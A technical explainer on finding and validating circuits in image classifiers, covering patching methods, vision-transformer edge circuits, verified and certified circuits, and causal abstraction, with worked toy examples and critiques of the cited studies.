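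The most direct way to score a component is to patch it and see how the output changes, which takes a separate run for every component. A faster method estimates all the changes from the gradient. If $a$ is a component's activation, $\tilde a$ its replacement and $M$ the measured output, the estimate is

$$\Delta M \approx (\tilde a - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. If $M = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and patching changes $a$ from 3 to 0, the estimate is −3, but the true change is −2 because $M$ cannot fall below zero.

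*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) prunes a network while preserving a single feature's activation. It scores the filters in earlier layers with methods developed to make networks smaller, and keeps those the feature depends on. Researchers can draw the results as diagrams like the ones they previously made by hand.

Scores for single components can miss backups. If either of two units is enough to recognise a zebra, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Some programs avoid this by removing one component at a time and measuring again after each removal. The result may then depend on the order of removal, as with sufficient pixel sets.

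### Zero, mean and resampled patching

The circuit found also depends on what replaces the patched activations. Zero patching sets them to zero, mean patching uses their average over many images, and resampled patching uses their values on another image. In a small invented classifier, these three methods give three different circuits.

The classifier has three units. The stripe unit $s$ outputs 1 for zebras and 0 for other animals. The constant unit $c$ always outputs 2. The direction unit $d$ outputs 0 if the animal faces left and 2 if it faces right. Half of the animals face each way, and one in ten is a zebra. The lead of "zebra" over its closest rival is

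$$2s + c + 2\,\lvert d - 1\rvert - 5,$$

where two ReLUs compute $\lvert d - 1\rvert$. For a zebra facing right, the lead is 2 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 1. The table shows the lead after patching one unit at a time. A negative number means that the classifier no longer answers "zebra", so the patched unit belongs in the circuit.

| Replacement | Stripe unit patched | Constant unit patched | Direction unit patched | Circuit |
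|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −1 | 1 | Stripe, constant |
| Mean | −0.8 | 1 | −1 | Stripe, direction |
| Value from another animal | −1 | 1 | 1 | Stripe |

Zero patching marks the constant unit as important because the unit never takes the value zero, even though it carries no information about the image. Mean patching marks the direction unit as important because its average is 1, which would mean an animal facing neither way. The later ReLUs never receive that value from a real image in this set. Resampling avoids both problems here because every replacement is a value the unit produces on a real image, but in a larger network it can still combine activations that would never occur together.

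The result of resampling also depends on which image supplies the values. If the second image shows another zebra, patching the stripe unit has no effect, and the program finds no circuit. Researchers therefore choose pairs of images that differ in whatever they want to explain, and this choice partly determines what the circuit can contain.

### Class circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used resampling to find circuits in vision transformers. They looked for important connections, whereas earlier circuit research on image models had mostly looked for important units, channels or features. A transformer's components are attention heads, which move information between image patches, and small fully connected networks called MLP blocks. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later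 components take as input. A connection, or edge, is the part of one component's input that comes from one earlier component. Removing an edge leaves the earlier component's other connections intact, which helps when that component has several functions.

For each photograph $x$ the method needs an altered copy $\tilde x$ without the object. The researchers used a dataset in which a program had cut the object out of each photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. If $r_u$ is what component $u$ adds to the residual stream, the patched input to component $v$ is

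$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Edges in the circuit therefore carry information from the photograph with the zebra, and all other edges carry information from the copy without it. The program tries removing the edges one at a time. An edge stays out if removing it has little enough effect on the score for the target class.

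The researchers call a circuit faithful if

$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon,$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges, $E_C$ is the circuit, $M$ measures performance and $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss. They used classification accuracy for $M$ and a measure based on logits to choose the edges, so the program did not directly optimise the number that judged it.

The researchers tested ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP. They derived each circuit from 128 photographs that the model had classified correctly. On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges kept nearly perfect accuracy. The best competing method, which estimates scores from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. It is less clear how many classes the result covers, because the main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class but the appendix lists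 pruning thresholds for only 20. The researchers set each class's threshold to preserve more than 80 per cent of performance, and the thresholds for ViT-B range from 0.016 to 0.072.

The accuracy figure covers only photographs of the target class. A circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would score perfectly on zebras, so the figure alone doesn't show that a circuit can distinguish zebras from horses. Żukowska and colleagues have some evidence on this point. When they combined the circuits for two classes, the model could tell those classes apart without further training.

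Related classes also had similar circuits. The researchers measured similarity as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits for two breeds of corgi were much more similar to each other than to the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit was most similar to the circuits for rifles. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that the overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

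The most convincing test used circuits to change what OpenCLIP does. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word such as "orange" to a picture, and the model gives that word as the class. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits behind such errors by comparing pictures with and without the added text. They then subtracted the text's typical effect from the activations of the circuit's components. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, and accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 34.7 to 50.0 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. For text around the border, clean accuracy fell further, from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent.

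The researchers reported results at the strength that cut the attack's success by 90 per cent, so they partly chose the size of that fall. The loss of accuracy is more informative. Changing equally large sets of edges outside the circuit did not have the same effect. The circuits therefore contain connections that matter for reading the added word, although the experiment does not show how the model reads it.

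A small circuit in a transformer is also much harder to read than one for curves. ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the researchers let all the heads in a layer share one input to reduce the number of edges. That leaves roughly 2,000 edges, so a circuit with a tenth of them has about 200. Each edge carries the whole output of a head or an MLP block, which is several hundred numbers for each image patch. Knowing which edges matter narrows the search but doesn't explain what those numbers represent. Żukowska and colleagues suggest studying the individual units behind each edge next.

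### What a test on chosen images can miss

Żukowska and colleagues kept the original backgrounds in their altered photographs so that the circuits would describe how the model recognises the object and not its surroundings. But the edges outside the circuit still carry information about the background. If a model recognises cows partly by the grass, the patched network can still use the grass, even though no edge in the circuit is there for that purpose. The circuit could then appear to recognise cows by shape alone. An auditor looking for this kind of shortcut would need different image pairs, such as the same cow on grass and on sand.

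The choice of photographs also affects the result. When the researchers repeated the search for one class with different samples of photographs, the similarity between the circuits was 0.6 to 0.8. At that level, two circuits of 200 edges would share about 150 to 178 of them. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. Chance differences between the samples could also explain some of them.

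Researchers must also choose how to measure agreement between the circuit and the full network. Suppose the full network gives "zebra" a logit of 9 and "horse" a logit of 2, while the circuit gives 3 and 2.9. Both predict "zebra", so they agree on accuracy, but zebra's lead over horse has fallen from 7 to 0.1. Averaging the lead over several images can also hide errors. If the full network's lead is 4 on each of two images and the circuit's leads are 1 and 7, the averages are identical, although the circuit is off by 3 on each image.

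Even with a well-chosen measure, a test covers only the images in it. If a circuit agrees with the full network on 128 new photographs chosen at random, it could still disagree on up to about 2.3 per cent of similar photographs, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing more photographs would lower that figure, but only for images from the same source. It would guarantee nothing about photographs taken in fog or altered to make the circuit and the network disagree.

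## Circuits with proven guarantees

Neural network verification can cover some of the images that such a test leaves out. Hadad and colleagues use it to find circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's under every small change to a few chosen images.

### Agreement across a region of images

A circuit can match the full network exactly on one image and fail on a nearly identical one. For example, a network might have one pixel $x$ and two units, $a = x$ and $b = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6)$, whose sum is the logit. At $x = 0.5$, $b$ outputs 0, so a circuit that keeps only $a$ and sets $b$ to zero gives the correct logit of 0.5. At $x = 0.7$, the network's logit is 1.7, but the circuit's is 0.7.

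Hadad and colleagues call a circuit $C$ input-robust if

$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \lVert f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta.$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit, and $\bar C$ is everything outside the circuit, held at fixed values $\alpha$ such as zero. The region $Z$ contains every image whose pixels all lie within $\epsilon$ of a chosen image, and $\delta$ is the largest permitted difference in output. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the circuit containing only $a$ is input-robust around $x = 0.5$ for $\epsilon = 0.1$, because $b$ stays at zero up to $x = 0.6$. It is not input-robust for $\epsilon = 0.2$.

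Their other condition deals with the choice of replacement values, which can change the circuit that a search finds. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen image $x$,

$$\forall \alpha \in H_{\bar C}(Z):\quad \lVert f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta,$$

where $H_{\bar C}(Z)$ contains all the activations that the outside components can have when the full network processes an image in $Z$. The image now stays fixed while the patched values vary. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, unit $b$ can take any value from 0 to 1, so the circuit's logit can reach 1.5 when it should be 0.5, and the circuit fails this condition too.

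A verifier normally checks one network at a time, but these conditions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network. To check input robustness, they give both halves the same image and fix the components outside the circuit at $\alpha$ in the copy. The verifier then searches the region for an image on which the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is input-robust.

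For patching robustness, the circuit's half processes the chosen image, while the full network's half processes any image from the region and passes its activations to the components outside the circuit. The program computes the full network's output on the chosen image beforehand, and the verifier compares the circuit's output with it. Checking both conditions together takes three linked copies.

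### Four grades of minimality

The full network always agrees with itself, so an explanation also needs a limit on size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, which they illustrate with a network that has two binary inputs and six units:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six units by XOR. Equal units cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. In this example, a circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for every input when the units outside it are set to zero.

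| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

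The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ works because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel. Removing only one leaves the other uncancelled, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is faithful by itself. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, which neither unit can compute alone. It is subset-minimal, although the circuit $\{v_1\}$ is smaller and shares no units with it.

The five-unit circuit is locally minimal as well as quasi-minimal, because removing any single unit breaks it. Removing $v_1$ leaves an output of 0, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and removing $v_4$ or $v_5$ leaves $x_1$. Hadad and colleagues mistakenly say that the circuit meets none of the stricter grades, though this doesn't affect their definitions. The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, since $v_6$ can be removed but $v_1$ can't. The five-unit circuit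 also shows how weak local minimality is, since one unit would be enough.

Weaker grades of minimality take fewer checks to reach, which matters because each check may be a slow verification query. In a network of 72 filters, a binary search removes whole blocks of filters to find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. This takes about seven checks and gives a quasi-minimal circuit. A greedy pass tries removing each filter once, which takes 72 checks. Repeating the pass until no single filter can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit but may take about 2,600 checks.

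### Monotonicity and blocking sets

On the XOR network, greedy removal stops at the five-unit circuit whatever order it tries the units in, because only $v_6$ can be removed alone and the procedure never tries removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. Hadad and colleagues prove that the same can happen in networks with ReLUs. For instance, if a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, removing any one term changes the output, but removing the first two together does not.

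The procedure gets stuck because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For example, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful. Any set of pixels containing a sufficient set is itself sufficient, but tests of circuit faithfulness often aren't monotonic.

One greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic. Suppose the finished circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit, and take any component that is in the finished circuit but not in the smaller one. The procedure kept that component because removing it from the circuit at that stage broke faithfulness. But the components left after that removal included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they were faithful, which is a contradiction.

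Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic under three conditions. The test must check input and patching robustness together, and the patching region must contain the input region. Finally, if some units take their values from one image in the patching region and the rest take theirs from another, some single image in the region must be able to produce the combined pattern. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with its value on the current image. Under these conditions, that value was already an allowed patch when the smaller circuit passed, so the larger circuit passes too.

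Free mixing is a demanding condition. The units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ can each reach 0.5, but not at the same $x$. Most networks have units that depend on each other in similar ways. Hadad and colleagues made the patching region slightly larger than the input region in their minimality experiment, but they don't report checking for free mixing. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that the circuits from that experiment are subset-minimal.

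A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues study how small a faithful circuit could be by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Suppose the blocking sets found so far are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$. The smallest set that shares a component with each of them is $\{a, c\}$, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two components. If $\{a, c\}$ passes the test, it is a smallest faithful circuit. If not, the program searches for larger blocking sets, which may raise the bound.

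The bound also depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ from the full network changes the output, so each of these units is a blocking set by itself. The method would give a lower bound of five units for a faithful circuit, although $v_1$ alone is enough.

Hadad and colleagues computed the bound for 50 MNIST images, using blocking sets of up to three units. With 34 units there are 6,579 such sets, so they divided the queries among 14 parallel processes. No greedy circuit was smaller than its bound, and some matched it. If a circuit matches a valid bound, no smaller circuit exists, which the researchers could not have known from the greedy search alone.

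### Tests on four small networks

The main experiments covered image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and TaxiNet, a network that outputs a number for steering an aircraft along a runway. The components were single units for MNIST and whole convolutional filters for the others. The researchers derived each circuit from three test images. For the classifiers, these were correctly classified images from a single class. For comparison, the researchers ran the same greedy search but checked each removal only on the three images. A verifier then tested whether the resulting circuits were input-robust.

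| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 72 | 34 | 48 | 8 |
| Allowed change per pixel, $\epsilon$ | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Sampled circuit, average size | 16.5 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Sampled circuits that were robust | 46.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Time per sampled circuit | 0.23 s | 0.31 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
| Proven circuit, average size | 19.2 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
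| Time per proven circuit | 2,971 s | 612 s | 991 s | 180 s |

All the proven circuits were robust, as the method requires. Most sampled circuits failed even for such small changes, while the proven ones needed only between one and three more components on average. On MNIST, the proven circuits contained most of the units in the sampled circuits and added about four others. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, though, because the sampled search never tried altered copies of the three images. Including some might have produced more robust circuits in far less time than the 50 minutes a proof took on CIFAR-10.

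The robustness and size of the circuits depend heavily on the size of the region. When Hadad and colleagues halved $\epsilon$ on MNIST to 0.005, 46 per cent of the sampled circuits were robust. At 0.05, none were, and the proven circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 units. A guarantee for changes of this size therefore requires keeping most of the network, so the circuit is only slightly simpler than the network itself.

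To see what a proof adds to a circuit, the researchers also compared the proven circuit with the sampled one on a single CIFAR-10 picture of a bird. The proven circuit had a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. In an altered copy of the picture, much of the alteration was below the bird, and only this filter, out of the proven circuit's four in the first layer, responded strongly and positively there. The extra filter may help stabilise the output, but one picture is weak evidence, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

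### What the tolerance leaves open

For the classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compared the circuit with the full network only on the logit of the correct class. They allowed a difference of up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on GTSRB. These proofs don't guarantee that the circuit and the network predict the same class. For an image of a 7, if the network gives "7" a logit of 5 and "1" a logit of 4, a circuit that gives them 5 and 9 matches the logit for "7" exactly but predicts "1".

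A circuit can also fail the condition without changing the prediction. On MNIST, the researchers tried another criterion that required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this criterion, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits were robust, compared with 19.2 per cent under the main one. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 units and the proven ones averaged 12.0. The new criterion is closer to what a user cares about, but it doesn't cover the other eight digits.

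The patching experiments started from circuits that the greedy search had found with zero or mean patching, and tested whether they were patching-robust. The regions and tolerances differ from those in the previous table.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero patching, average size | 65.1 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 5.8 |
| Zero patching, robust | 46.4% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 57.1% |
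| Mean patching, average size | 64.1 | 19.2 | 33.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean patching, robust | 33.3% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 63.3% |
| Proven circuit, average size | 65.6 | 17.0 | 34.3 | 5.4 |
| Time per proven circuit | 5,409 s | 715 s | 2,907 s | 176 s |

On CIFAR-10, with a permitted logit difference of 0.1, the proven circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they barely narrow down where the computation happens. The robustness percentages for CIFAR-10 are also less certain than the others, because the verifier timed out in 31 per cent of cases and the researchers excluded those.

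On MNIST, the proven circuits were smaller than the others, even though the requirement was stricter. This is probably because the patched values come from images almost identical to the chosen one, so they carry nearly the same information as the activations they replace, whereas zero and mean patching remove that information. In the one-pixel example, the empty circuit is patching-robust for $\epsilon = 0.1$ because both units get their values from an image with a pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6, so the logit differs from the correct 0.5 by at most 0.1.

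In Hadad and colleagues' minimality experiment, one search returned an empty circuit that met both conditions, and they excluded it from the results. Patching robustness shows that a circuit tolerates small disturbances in the rest of the network. Showing that the circuit produces the classification would require patching in values from images that lack the object, as in the tests on vision transformers.

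### Stability when the examples change

A circuit also depends on the photographs used to find it, as Żukowska and colleagues found with vision transformers. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much small edits to this set of photographs can affect the circuit, where each edit adds, removes or replaces one image. The method needs no neural network verifier and works with any program that finds circuits.

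The method runs the program on many random selections of the examples and counts how often it picks each component. For ImageNet, the researchers used 50 photographs of each class. In each run they deleted each photograph with probability $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which left 20 on average. The program then scored the channels (the outputs of single filters) in four layers by their relevance to the class and kept the highest-scoring channels, up to a fixed share of each layer.

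After 1,000 runs, the method certifies a channel as part of the circuit if the program almost always picks it, and as outside the circuit if the program almost never picks it. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the channel out. "Almost always" means with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, which the researchers set to 0.95. Since 1,000 runs give only an estimate of that probability, the method uses a statistical test to check whether there is enough evidence to certify a channel. The test accounts for judging 3,840 channels at once, so with 99.9 per cent confidence none of the certificates is wrong.

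The certificate works because an edit to one photograph makes no difference in runs that delete that photograph. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, only 40 per cent of runs keep it. If the program picks a channel in more than 95 per cent of runs, it must therefore still pick it in more than 55 per cent after the edit, which is a majority. For $r$ edits, the share of runs that delete every edited photograph is $p_{\text{del}}^r$, so the channel keeps its majority as long as

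$$\tau - \left(1 - p_{\text{del}}^r\right) \ge \tfrac12.$$

Solving for the largest whole number of edits gives the certified radius:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, so the certified radius is 1. Two edits could lower a channel's share of the runs from 95 to 31 per cent. A radius of 5 requires a deletion probability of about 0.89, which would leave five or six of the 50 photographs in a typical run.

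The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that every certified decision stays the same after up to $r$ edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. After one edit, a channel's share could fall from 96 to 56 per cent. Most runs would still pick the channel, but rerunning the whole procedure would lead to an abstention, and the channel would drop out of the circuit. Channels on which the method had abstained could also become certified. The proof therefore guarantees that one edit can't turn a certified channel into one that most runs reject, or the reverse, but the new circuit may differ from the old one.

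A radius of 1 is also small for the problem that motivated the method, since a new sample of photographs may replace all 50. Larger radii need more examples. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with a radius of 59 were still more accurate than uncertified ones on all five test sets. With only 50, that radius would leave no photographs in about 60 per cent of runs, and accuracy fell.

Experiments give some evidence that the circuits are stable beyond the proven radius. Anani and colleagues repeated the circuit search on other collections of images of the same classes. The certified circuits generally shared more channels with their ImageNet counterparts than the uncertified circuits did with theirs. They made this comparison at the circuit sizes where certification improved accuracy most, which probably favours their method.

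### Circuits more accurate than the network

To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues set all channels outside it to zero and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class. The table gives average results for ResNet-101, a residual network with 101 layers. Size is the share of channels kept, and each result uses the size that gave the highest accuracy on that test set.

| Test images | Full network | Uncertified circuit | Size | Certified circuit | Size |
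|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (images that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% | 40% | 93% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 57% | 72% | 70% | 92% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O (objects from outside the thousand classes) | 81% | 93% | 70% | 98% | 42% |

The certified circuits are smaller than ordinary ones and score higher on every test set. Finding one takes only 2.4 seconds, compared with about 1 second for an ordinary circuit, because the program computes the relevance scores for each photograph once and reuses them in all 1,000 runs. Keeping every channel that most runs picked gave lower accuracy with the same number of runs, so both the high threshold and the averaging contribute to the result.

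The gains depend on the set-up, however. When the program scored channels by their average activation instead of their relevance, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80 to 82 per cent. On a vision transformer, the best certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. The researchers also measured accuracy on ImageNet with the same photographs they used to find the circuits. ImageNet-C consists of blurred ImageNet photographs, so only the other three test sets contain different images.

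The researchers conclude that certification removes channels that respond to misleading cues. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Leaving those out made the circuit 34 per cent smaller and improved its accuracy by 26 per cent.

A circuit that is more accurate than the full network is flawed as an explanation of it, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. If ResNet-101 uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful circuit should include the channels that respond to wrists. On ImageNet, the network classifies about 78 per cent of the images correctly and the certified circuits about 95 per cent, so they can give the same answer on at most 83 per cent. On ImageNet-A, they can agree on at most 13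 per cent. The circuits classify most of the ImageNet-A images correctly, so they reveal little about why the network fails on them.

### Circuits biased towards their own class

The high scores could have a simpler cause than the removal of misleading cues. Suppose a classifier has one unit for crocodiles and one for birds, and each unit's output is the logit for its class. For a photograph of a crocodile with a bird on its back, the crocodile unit outputs 2 and the bird unit outputs 3, so the network answers "bird". The crocodile circuit leaves out the bird unit, so its bird logit is always 0. For this photograph, its logits are 2 and 0, and it correctly answers "crocodile". For a photograph of a bird alone, the units output 0.2 and 3, but the circuit's logits are 0.2 and 0, so it wrongly answers "crocodile".

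This circuit would get a perfect score on a test that uses only photographs of crocodiles, even though it is wrong about every bird. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, in both the main experiments and the appendices, so their results don't rule out a bias toward that class. They found that accuracy falls when a circuit grows beyond its best size, which they attribute to competing or misleading features. Class bias would produce the same pattern, since a larger circuit includes more channels that support other classes.

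The result for ImageNet-O suggests some bias. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced this collection, whose images show objects from outside the thousand ImageNet classes. It includes only images that ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, confidently assigned to one of those classes. No answer from the list can be correct, so the circuits' score of 98 per cent must count answers that name a class the picture doesn't show. The full ResNet-101 scored 81 per cent, so the certified circuits gave these wrong answers even more often.

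This does not prove that the crocodile circuit would label every picture a crocodile. The images in ImageNet-O were chosen because a similar network mistook them for a listed class, so they are unusually likely to trigger that class. ImageNet-A, by contrast, leaves out images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The full network's 7 per cent on ImageNet-A is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the circuits' 94 per cent could reflect better features, class bias or both.

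A direct test would run each circuit on images of all the other classes and count how often it wrongly predicts its own class. Żukowska and colleagues came closer to this when they tested combined circuits. Hadad and colleagues' criterion has a similar gap, because it checks only the logit of the correct class, and only around images of that class.

Such tests would cover only a sample of images, so their results would need error bounds. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for claims about what happens when researchers intervene on a network. The intervals stay valid even if researchers check them after every test and stop once they have enough evidence. In experiments on MNIST and on circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The intervals apply only to the stated mix of interventions,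 which for a crocodile circuit would have to include photographs of birds.

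## When a network counts as running a given algorithm

Even a proven circuit shows only where in a network a computation happens. An explanation should also state what the network computes there, ideally as an algorithm simple enough for a person to follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish algorithms that faithfully interpret a network from "just-so" stories with no connection to its inner workings. They count an algorithm as faithful when it is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects.

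### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger and colleagues describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The network's variables are its activations, and it may have millions, while the algorithm may have only three or four variables. A researcher assigns a group of activations to each variable of the algorithm and specifies how to translate those activations into the variable's value. The algorithm abstracts the network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

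Suppose a network looks at pictures of three handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and outputs 1 if it sees an odd number of ones. Someone proposes that it runs this algorithm:

$$v = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y = v \oplus x_3,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the digits and $\oplus$ is exclusive or. They also claim that a particular group of units holds $v$. An interchange intervention tests this claim with resampled patching. The researcher runs the network on one set of pictures, the base, but gives the chosen units the activations they have on another set, the source. In the algorithm, they replace $v$ in the same way.

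If the base is (1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 1), then $v = 1 \oplus 1 = 0$ in the source and $x_3 = 0$ in the base. After the swap, the algorithm predicts $y = 0 \oplus 0 = 0$, and the network passes if it also outputs 0. Without the swap, the network outputs 1 for both the base and the source, so repeating either output would not pass.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that the network passes:

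$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N(b_i,\, H \leftarrow H(s_i)) = A(b_i,\, v \leftarrow v(s_i))\,\big].$$

Here $N$ is the network's output, $A$ is the algorithm's output, $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and the source, and $H$ is the activations of the chosen units. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

This score can distinguish between networks that give the same answers. Another network might compute $w = x_2 \oplus x_3$ and then $y = x_1 \oplus w$, which also gives the right answer for every set of pictures. If the chosen units hold $w$ instead of $v$, the network fails some of the swaps.

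| Base | Source | $v$ in the source | Predicted output | Output if the units hold $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Over all 64 pairs of bit patterns, this network and a network in which the chosen units had no effect on the output would each pass exactly half the swaps. With two possible outputs, the baseline for the score is therefore 50 per cent.

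A network may also spread a value over several units, as it often does with features. Suppose two units output $h_1 = v + x_3$ and $h_2 = v - x_3$, and later layers recover $v$ and $x_3$ from them. In the first swap in the table, the base gives (1, 1) and the source gives (1, −1). Copying only $h_1$ changes nothing, and copying only $h_2$ changes both $v$ and $x_3$. The network outputs 1 in both cases, so it fails the test. But the researcher can convert the activations to the coordinates $v = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $x_3 = (h_1 - h_2)/2$, swap only $v$, and convert back. This gives activations of (0, 0), and the network outputs 0 as predicted.

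An invertible conversion of this kind is called an alignment map. The usual way to find one is distributed alignment search, which trains the map by gradient descent until swaps in the new coordinates give the outputs the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher measures the final score on held-out swaps.

### When the map does the computing

A trained map could do the computing itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The match holds for all swaps of values that real inputs can produce.

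The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, which is true of images because each pixel can take only finitely many values. Every layer must give different activations for different inputs. For each possible output, every layer must have some activations that lead to it. The network must be able to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them. Finally, the network must solve the task.

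The digit example shows why a match is possible. If different pictures always give different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the pictures from the activations, compute $v$ itself, and assign it a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map can convert the result into whatever activations make the network output the predicted answer. Such a map would "find" $v$ even in the network that computes $w$. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

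The second assumption may also fail in some image classifiers. The toy edge detector outputs 0, 0, 0 for both the row 1, 1, 0, 0 and an all-black row, so any map applied to those activations gives the same result for both rows. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the assumption. However, ReLUs and pooling in a convolutional network can discard differences between inputs.

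The experiments used a toy task and language models, not image classifiers. In the toy task, a small fully connected network received four lists of four numbers and had to determine whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, that is, whether the two pairs were both equal or both unequal. One candidate algorithm computes the two inner equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, the score for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network stores the equalities. That evidence disappeared with non-linear maps, because the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

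Another candidate algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, since the network did seem to keep the information. So even on a tiny network, they did not find a map that worked for this algorithm, although the theorem covers any algorithm.

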